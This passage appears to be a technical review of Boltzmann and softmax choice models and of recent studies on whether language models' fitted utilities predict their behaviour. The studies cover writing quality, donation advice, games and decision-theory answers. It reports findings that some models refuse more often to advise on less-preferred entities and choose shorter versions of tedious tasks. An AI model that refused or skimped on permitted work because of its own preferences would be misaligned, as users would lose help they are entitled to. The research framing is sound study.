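Suppose a gardener picks the side length of a square flower bed, anywhere from 0 to 1 metre, and likes all sizes equally. The probability that the side is longer than half a metre is 0.5 if the model gives equal weight to equal ranges of side length, but 0.75 if it gives equal weight to equal ranges of area, because a side longer than 0.5 metres means an area above 0.25 square metres. The utilities and the temperature are the same in both cases. A finite menu doesn't require this choice of weighting, because the softmax formula counts each listed option once.

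Pitis suggests that his argument might extend to continuous actions once the analyst has chosen a measure, but he treats the measure as an input that the axioms do not supply. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the Boltzmann form, weights actions evenly in whatever coordinates its designer has chosen, so describing the same actions in other coordinates would change its behaviour at the same temperature.

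The probability of choosing a good action also depends on how wide the range of good actions is. Suppose a machine has a dial from 0 to 1, settings below 0.01 have utility 3, and all others have utility 0. At T = 1, an agent offered one good setting and one bad one picks the good one 95% of the time. If the agent can choose any setting, and the dial is weighted evenly before utility is taken into account, the good settings have a total weight of 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.20 and the rest have 0.99, so it picks a good one only 17% of the time. An analyst who expected 95% would conclude that the agent is much noisier than it is.

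If the range has no upper limit, there may be no distribution. When every positive number has the same utility, the total weight is infinite and no scaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. Whether a distribution exists can also depend on the temperature. If the utility of a is −ln(1 + a), the weight is (1 + a) raised to the power −1/T, and the total is 1 at T = 0.5 but infinite at T = 1. With only two of these numbers as options, the choice probabilities are well defined at every temperature.

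### Paths and steps

There are two natural ways to apply the softmax formula to a sequence of actions. Path softmax treats each complete sequence as one option and weights it by exp(total reward/T). *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, uses a distribution of this kind to learn from demonstrations. Step softmax applies the formula separately at each step and weights each action by the reward the agent expects from then on.

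*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) gives an example in which they disagree. An agent first chooses one of three actions. Action 1 leads to a second choice between two endings, each worth 1. Action 2 leads to a single ending worth 1, and action 3 to a single ending worth 0. The table shows the probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Inverse temperature β | Path softmax | Step softmax |
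|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 | 59%, 30%, 11% | 42%, 42%, 16% |
| Very large | 67%, 33%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |

Path softmax favours action 1 because action 1 has two good endings, and this happens even when the agent makes no mistakes. In another of Rahme's examples, one road leads to a single route and the other to 99 equally good routes, and the agent takes the second road 99 times as often. Rahme considers this desirable in an artificial agent because it encourages exploration and makes the agent more robust. As a description of someone's preferences, it has the same fault as in the red and blue bus example. An analyst who sees the agent choose action 1 in 59% of cases and action 2 in 30%, and assumes step softmax, will infer that action 1 is worth about 0.7 more than action 2, though both lead to a reward of 1.

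Path softmax can strongly favor bad gambles when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action earns 2, a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and T is 1. The gamble earns 1 on average, so step softmax picks it 27% of the time. If we instead weight every path by its probability and by exp(total reward), the gamble gets 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9, or about 2,204, against 7.4 for the safe action, and the agent gambles 99.7% of the time. Rahme explains that such an agent acts as though it could choose its luck, subject to a penalty that depends on how unlikely the outcome is.

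If paths can be any length, their total weight can again be infinite. With two actions at every step, the number of paths can double with each extra step. Rahme shows that, provided no step has a positive reward, a length penalty that cuts a path's weight by more than half per step keeps the total finite.

Step softmax avoids these two problems, but it treats every step as a fresh draw, whereas people often repeat the same mistake.

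### Replies of several tokens

A language model applies the softmax formula with decoding temperature τ separately at each token, so lowering τ can reverse which of two multi-token replies is more likely.

Suppose a model can give three two-token replies, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 at τ = 1. The first two replies start with the same token, which therefore has probability 0.6, and the third starts with a different token, which has probability 0.4. At τ = 0.5, the sampler squares these first-token probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, and rescales them to 69% and 31%. The first two replies split the 69% equally, so the three replies have probabilities of 35%, 35% and 31%. A Boltzmann choice over whole replies would instead square 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and rescale the results to 26%, 26% and 47%.

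| τ | Third reply, lowering τ at each token | Third reply, Boltzmann choice over whole replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 61% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |

At τ = 1, the log-odds of the third reply over the first are 0.29. Halving τ should double them to 0.58, but with token-by-token sampling it changes them to −0.12.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ in general and call their supposed equivalence a common misconception. *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to how often the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The sampler does this at every token, while a Boltzmann choice over whole replies does it only once.

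*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows how to make token-by-token sampling match a Boltzmann choice over whole replies, by multiplying each token's weight by a correction for what may follow it. In the example, two continuations follow the shared token with probability 0.5 each, so the correction is the sum of their squares, 0.5. The corrected weight is 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. The other token has only one continuation, so its weight stays at 0.16. These weights give probabilities of 53% and 47%, the same as a Boltzmann choice over whole replies. At the last token nothing follows, so the two procedures agree. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) expresses the correction through the Rényi entropy of the continuations, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them, which cannot be calculated from the next-token scores alone.

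Nobody can list every possible long reply, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their algorithm writes a reply, picks a random position and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps either the old or the new version, with a probability that depends on how likely each one is. In the example, if it rewrites from the first token at τ = 1 to approximate the distribution at τ = 0.5, it always accepts a move from a reply with probability 0.3 to the third reply, which has probability 0.4, and accepts the reverse move 75% of the time. After enough repetitions, the algorithm produces the third reply 47% of the time.

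Neither procedure necessarily measures what a model prefers, because both start from the probability of a piece of text. If the first two replies are paraphrases, the answer they share was already the more likely one. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking for one-letter answers, as in the portfolio experiment.

### Repairs and what they require

The nested logit model deals with duplicates by sorting the options into groups, or nests. Within a nest, the agent follows the softmax formula with its own temperature, T_in. The nest as a whole has the value

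V = T_in · ln( sum of exp(utility/T_in) over its members )

and the agent chooses between nests with weights exp(V/T_out). If the two temperatures are equal, this is the ordinary softmax formula. When T_in is lower, similar options take probability mostly from one another. For Pitis's eleven replies, with the ten paraphrases in one nest, the results are:

| T_in divided by T_out | Ten paraphrases together | The distinct reply |
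|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 44% |
| Near 0 | 50% | 50% |

The analyst has to supply the nests and the ratio of temperatures. Two-option answers can help only if the members of a nest differ in utility. Suppose the red bus has a utility 0.5 higher than both the blue bus and the car, T_out is 1 and T_in is 1/3. The traveller picks the red bus over the car 62% of the time and splits evenly between the car and the blue bus, so the product rule predicts that she will pick red over blue 62% of the time. She picks it 82% of the time, which suggests that the buses belong in the same nest. If all three options have equal utility, every pair splits evenly and the analyst can't infer the nests from the answers.

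Another fix is to multiply each option's weight by its probability under a reference policy, which describes how the agent would choose if the utilities had no influence. Giving the distinct reply a reference probability of 1/2 and each paraphrase 1/20 restores the even split. The usual way of training language models on human preferences has this form, with the model before this training as the reference. If one reply has a reference probability of 0.02 and another 0.2, and the first earns 2 more in reward at T = 1, the odds of the first over the second are 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the second is still more likely despite its lower reward.

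For a person, the reference policy is harder to find. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues identify it with the choices someone makes when there is no time to deliberate. An experimenter cannot isolate it from two-option answers collected at one temperature, because it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of each option, just as a higher utility would, and the answers still satisfy the product rule. If the experimenter can raise the temperature, only the part of the log-odds due to utility shrinks.

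The base measure serves the same purpose for continuous actions. If the gardener chooses each size equally often when offered any two, but chooses a side longer than half a metre 75% of the time when free to pick any size, a base measure uniform in area fits her choices. But some base measure will fit any set of free choices, so an analyst who estimates the measure from those choices needs new data, gathered after the utilities have changed, to test the model.

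For sequences, using soft values fixes the problem. The soft value of a situation is T · ln( sum of exp(Q/T) ), where Q is the value of each action available there. In Rahme's example at T = 1, the situation after action 1 has a soft value of 1 + ln 2 = 1.69, and the situation after action 2 has a soft value of 1. Step softmax with these values gives 59%, 30% and 11%, the same as path softmax. The two always agree when every action has a certain outcome. When outcomes are random, the soft Bellman equation, which defines these values, averages over them before taking exponentials. The agent then has a 27% chance of picking the gamble that earns 10 or nothing, rather than 99.7%.

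Soft values assume that the agent values having a choice, even between equally good endings. Pitis derives them from the additional axiom that the probability of picking an option depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. With utilities of 3 and 2 and a temperature of 1, the menu has a value of 3.313. Removing the worse option lowers that value by 0.313, so the probability of picking it is 1 − exp(−0.313), or 27%. Pitis acknowledges that this is a strong assumption and describes the use of soft values as a design decision. A single two-option question cannot test it, because no later choice depends on the answer. The experimenter would have to ask, for example, whether the agent would rather have A now or choose between A and B later.

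Soft values can also be infinite. In one of Pitis's examples, an action has a reward of -25 but doubles the value of everything that follows. The best plan avoids that action and has a value of 20. A Boltzmann agent sometimes takes it, however, and above a temperature of about 2.6 no finite soft value exists.

Standard software supplies none of this extra information. In TensorFlow's library for reinforcement learning agents, the Boltzmann policy wraps an existing policy and applies a temperature to it. The existing policy must provide logits, and the temperature applies only to discrete actions. The wrapper has no setting for nests, a reference policy or a base measure, and it rescales any logits it receives, whether or not they represent utilities. To use it for a steering angle, a programmer must first divide the range of angles into steps, and the spacing of the steps then acts as the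 base measure.

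## Whether binary answers predict what the agent does elsewhere

Utilities fitted to two-option answers can predict answers to other two-option questions. An experimenter may also want to know whether they predict what the agent does when it writes an essay, gives advice or plays a game. Most of the recent tests of this use language models, and they find that the utilities predict a model's advice well but have little or no detectable effect on the quality of its work.

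### Thurstonian utilities

Several of these studies fit utilities in the way that Mantas Mazeika and co-authors did in *Utility Engineering*. Their method uses Thurstone's normally distributed fluctuations and gives each outcome x its own mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x). If the fluctuations are independent,

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A computer adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed shares.

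A Thurstonian model differs from a Boltzmann fit more in its variances than in its use of a normal curve. A Boltzmann fit has one temperature, but in a Thurstonian model an outcome with a large variance adds noise to every comparison it appears in. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3. The agent picks A over B 76% of the time, B over C 62% and A over C 74%. Under a Boltzmann model, the odds of A over C would be the product of the other two odds, which gives 84%. A Thurstonian model can fit these answers exactly, so a good Thurstonian fit is not evidence for the Boltzmann model. With ten outcomes, the Thurstonian model has 18 free parameters and the Boltzmann fit has nine. The Thurstonian model still implies a single ranking, because the agent always picks the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time.

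*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the method to 144 scenarios, comparing every pair ten times for a total of 102,960 questions. It measures fit as the share of pairs in which most answers favour the option with the higher fitted mean utility. This measure depends only on the order of the means, so it doesn't test whether the gaps between them are the right size.

### Writing for a preferred outcome

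*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven language models write better when success would bring about an outcome they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four groups of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. Each of the 28 fits used thousands of questions and showed every sampled pair in both orders. On held-out pairs, the utilities predicted the model's choice 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case, above the 85% they required. Some of these questions were easy, since an option that saves 1,000 people usually beats one that saves a single person, but accuracy still averaged 92.1% for policies, which involve no such numbers.

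The writing test then had three steps:

1. Take one outcome from the top third of a model's ranking and one from the bottom third of the same group.
2. Give the model the same writing task twice, once with each outcome. The prompt describes a competition and promises that a sponsor will fund the outcome if the model's entry wins.
3. Have three other language models compare the two texts, in both orders, without seeing the outcomes. The majority decides, and ties are possible.

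The tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each combination of model, task and group had 75 pairs of outcomes, which made 8,400 comparisons in total. Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could tell better work from worse.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of wins for the first | 95% interval |
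|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the exhortation improved the work in 25 of them. In log-odds, the exhortation's effect was 1.2, while the upper end of the interval for the preferred outcome's effect was 0.14. The preferred outcome still had no effect when the models could reason before writing essays. The models had room to improve, because the texts they wrote for a preferred outcome were no better than their ordinary texts, and the exhortation had produced clearly better texts than those.

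The judges tied on 4,535 of the 8,400 comparisons, and the 51.2% figure excludes these ties. Counting each tie as half a win would lower it to about 50.6%. Excluding ties doesn't favour either side, but it means the result is based on 3,865 comparisons.

There are hints of an effect in two places. Grant abstracts written for the preferred outcome won 53.8% of their comparisons (interval 49.5% to 58.3%) and were about five words longer, though the difference in length was not significant after correcting for the number of features tested. Zhou and Ackerman also sorted the untied comparisons into ten equal bins by the gap in fitted utility, and the preferred side won 57.3% in the bin with the widest gaps. If the comparisons were independent, the best of ten bins would have a win rate this high by chance only about 2% of the time. But there was no reliable trend across all the bins, with the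 odds of a win rising by a factor of 1.03 per unit of utility (interval 0.93 to 1.14). The test would be worth repeating with wider gaps.

The gaps are uncertain because Zhou and Ackerman collected the choices at a sampling temperature of zero. With no random errors, the observed share for any pair across the two orders can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the answers show the ranking better than the gaps. The comparison between the top and bottom thirds is therefore better evidence than the lack of a trend.

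### Advice, refusals and games

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that language models' preferences predicted some of their behaviour. They asked five models to choose between every pair of 72 entities that could receive donations, five times per pair, and turned the choices into a ranking. They then compared this ranking with the models' behaviour in separate conversations. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

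| Behaviour | Rank correlation with the preferences |
|---|---|
| Ranking 36 of the entities in one reply | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising a user how to split $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing more often to advise on less preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 |

The high correlations for advice about two entities aren't surprising, because the request nearly repeats the original question and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. Splitting the $100,000 is a better test because it involves no pairs. The refusals are also informative because the models weren't asked to express a preference by refusing.

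Slama and colleagues also tested whether models answer reading questions more accurately when correct answers would earn money for an entity they prefer. Two of the five models did, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy. Two showed no relationship, and the fifth did slightly worse for entities it preferred. Slama and colleagues describe the effects as small. Even very small differences in accuracy can produce a correlation of 0.64 if they mostly follow the order of preference. They detected no effect on longer tasks in which the models acted as agents.

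Fitted preferences can also change between single decisions and games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment, first from one-off questions and then from their moves in strategic games. Both weights were higher in the one-off questions, so an experimenter who relied on those answers would expect more generous play than she would see. Concern about unequal payoffs, however, was close to zero in both settings.

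### Errors that persist

A prediction can also fail when the utilities are correct but the model that turns them into actions is wrong. Laidlaw and Dragan found an example in 2022 in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The players' goal is known, so the analyst doesn't have to infer their rewards, but the usual Boltzmann model still predicts their moves badly because the players keep making the same errors.

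Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential to whole policies:

probability of policy π ∝ exp( β · J(π) )

Here J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. Because a policy is a continuous object, the formula also needs a base measure. Laidlaw and Dragan chose one that favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation.

Suppose a commuter follows one of two policies every day. The first takes the fast route on 90% of days, the second on 10%, and the first is better by 2 in units of T. The odds that she follows the first are e² ≈ 7.4 to 1, so the predicted chance that she takes the fast route on the first day is 80%. If she takes the slow route that day, Bayes' rule divides the odds by 9, and the predicted chance of the fast route on the second day falls to 46%. After four slow days, it is 10%. A Boltzmann model that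 made the same prediction for the first day would still predict 80% after those four days.

To apply this to Overcooked, Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies from an approximation to the distribution and trained a neural network on the resulting games to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones. They then tested the network on recordings of people playing games of about three minutes in three kitchen layouts. In all three, the ordinary Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recordings of other people, although it had used no human data before the game began.

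The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary Boltzmann model. Laidlaw and Dragan set T to 0.1 for both models because higher values led to almost no reward, and did not fit it to how people played. With a fitted temperature, the ordinary model should do at least as well as random guessing, which is its high-temperature limit. Also, in most of the recorded actions, the player did nothing. Without those actions, the ordinary model predicted better, though still worse than the policy distribution. But no choice of temperature would let the ordinary model learn from a player's repeated mistakes.

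Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to cooperate with simulated players. Partners trained on the policy distribution consistently did better than partners trained on the ordinary Boltzmann model. But giving the partners a memory of the other player's actions made little difference, so the improvement may not have come from adapting to each player.

A later paper, *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), lets β vary with the situation but reports only limited preliminary results. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains assistants for a building game on eight models of human behaviour and tests each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained on rational or Boltzmann-rational models did worst. The best used piKL, which combines planning with imitation of people, much like the reference policies in the previous section.

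### A two-option question and an open one

A 2026 experiment on the language model Kimi K2.6 shows that a two-option question can miss a lot about an agent. The researchers trained Kimi on games against a copy of itself, in which each player decides whether to give up one point so that the other gets two. The training rewarded replies that earned more points than others in the same batch, which favours keeping the point. The researchers then asked Kimi about decision theory. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it causes and recommends keeping the point. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also considers what the action indicates about the copy's likely choice, and it can recommend giving the point up.

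In one question, Kimi had to say whether it agreed more with EDT or with CDT, after reading about a survey whose result might seem to support EDT. It chose CDT in 118 of 997 answers before the training (11.8%) and 253 of 998 afterwards (25.4%), so its log-odds of choosing CDT rose by 0.9, from −2.0 to −1.1. When Kimi answered an open question about which decision theory is correct, the share of answers naming CDT became 3.4 times as large after the training. Multiplying a probability by 3.4 raises its log-odds by at least ln 3.4, or 1.2, so the training seems to have had a larger effect on the open answers. But the two questions also differ in wording, and both estimates have sampling error.

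When Kimi didn't name CDT in answer to the open question, it mostly named functional or updateless decision theory, rivals of both CDT and EDT that the two-option question had left out. An experimenter with only the two-option answers would have seen a strong preference for EDT over CDT before the training, and might have concluded that EDT was Kimi's favourite theory.

Wording also mattered in yes-or-no questions. After the training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 answers that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in such a game, up from none before. But when asked whether an online forum that favours cooperation recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi never said yes, before or after the training. This experiment changed the model's behaviour and then measured its answers, so it can't show whether changing the answers would change the behaviour.

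### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that the utilities are artefacts of forced choice. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 language models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in abstract questions and in detailed moral dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, each did so at least 48% of the time, and some did so every time. Many forced answers may therefore hide indifference or uncertainty.

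After the neutral answers were dropped, the abstract ranking predicted forced choices in the dilemmas better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that some of the preferences were real and that forced answers to unclear questions had obscured them. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below. That doesn't prove that the preferences had vanished, because few decisive answers were left. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12, too few to connect all 16 values in one ranking.

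The rankings and the $100,000 split in Slama and colleagues' experiment are also evidence that forced choice didn't create all of the apparent preferences, since neither task uses pairs. The results could still be an artefact of asking for evaluations more generally, if models have consistent opinions about what is good whenever a prompt asks for an evaluation but those opinions don't influence anything else.

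Zhou and Ackerman favour a second explanation, that the utilities are real rankings but don't motivate the models, and even conclude that the preferences "affirmatively" fail to act as incentives. The results for exhortations and harmful causes partly support this, because both show that the judges could detect changes in quality. The results for harmful causes also show that models respond to a sentence about what their success would fund, but that response may come from a trained reluctance to help with harmful requests rather than a comparison of utilities.

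The third explanation is that the preferences had too little effect on this task to be detected. In three of the four groups, every outcome saved at least one life, so even the less preferred outcome was probably better than nothing. Writing well also affects the outcome only by raising the chance of winning. Suppose the preferred outcome is better by 4 in units of T, and a model believes that trying hard raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, so the difference in motivation is 0.4. If the model makes a Boltzmann choice about whether to try, and tries half the time for the less preferred outcome, it will try 60% of the time for the preferred one. If trying hard improves the work as much as the exhortation did, the preferred side will win about 52.6% of comparisons. This is inside the interval that Zhou and Ackerman found, so their result doesn't rule out motivation of this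 kind. It does count against much stronger effects, such as the 77% win rate the preferred side would have if the model tried hard every time for the preferred outcome and never for the other.

To test whether the inferred utilities are an artefact of the question format, an experimenter could measure preferences among the same outcomes using forced choices, choices that allow ties, ratings and divisions of a budget. If the ranking changes with the format, the utilities depend on the format as well as on the agent's preferences.

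To find out whether a writing task leaves enough room for a preference to affect the essay, she could train a preference into a model. Buchanan and Foster did something similar in the portfolio experiment, where they trained models to have a chosen attitude to risk. She might train a model to favour saving pandas, confirm that it does so in new choices with real effects, and then offer to fund panda conservation if its essay wins. If the essay doesn't improve, the writing task can't detect even a preference that influences the model elsewhere. If it does improve, the lack of an effect for untrained preferences becomes much stronger evidence that they don't motivate the model.

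She could also vary how much the model's effort affects the outcome. If the model's utilities motivate it, the difference in the quality of its work should grow as the gap in utility between the outcomes widens, and as good work does more to change the chance of getting them. To test this, she needs to know what the model believes, because a model that thinks the sponsor is fictional has no reason to try harder. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask models for their probabilities as well as their decisions, then infer the preferences that best explain the decisions given those probabilities.

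Giving the choices real consequences would remove some of the doubt about beliefs. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) requires 20 language models to carry out the tasks they choose, and finds that they pick the short version more often when a task is tedious than when it is creative. An experimenter could fit utilities to such choices and then assign tasks at random, to see whether a model also works less carefully on the ones it would have avoided.
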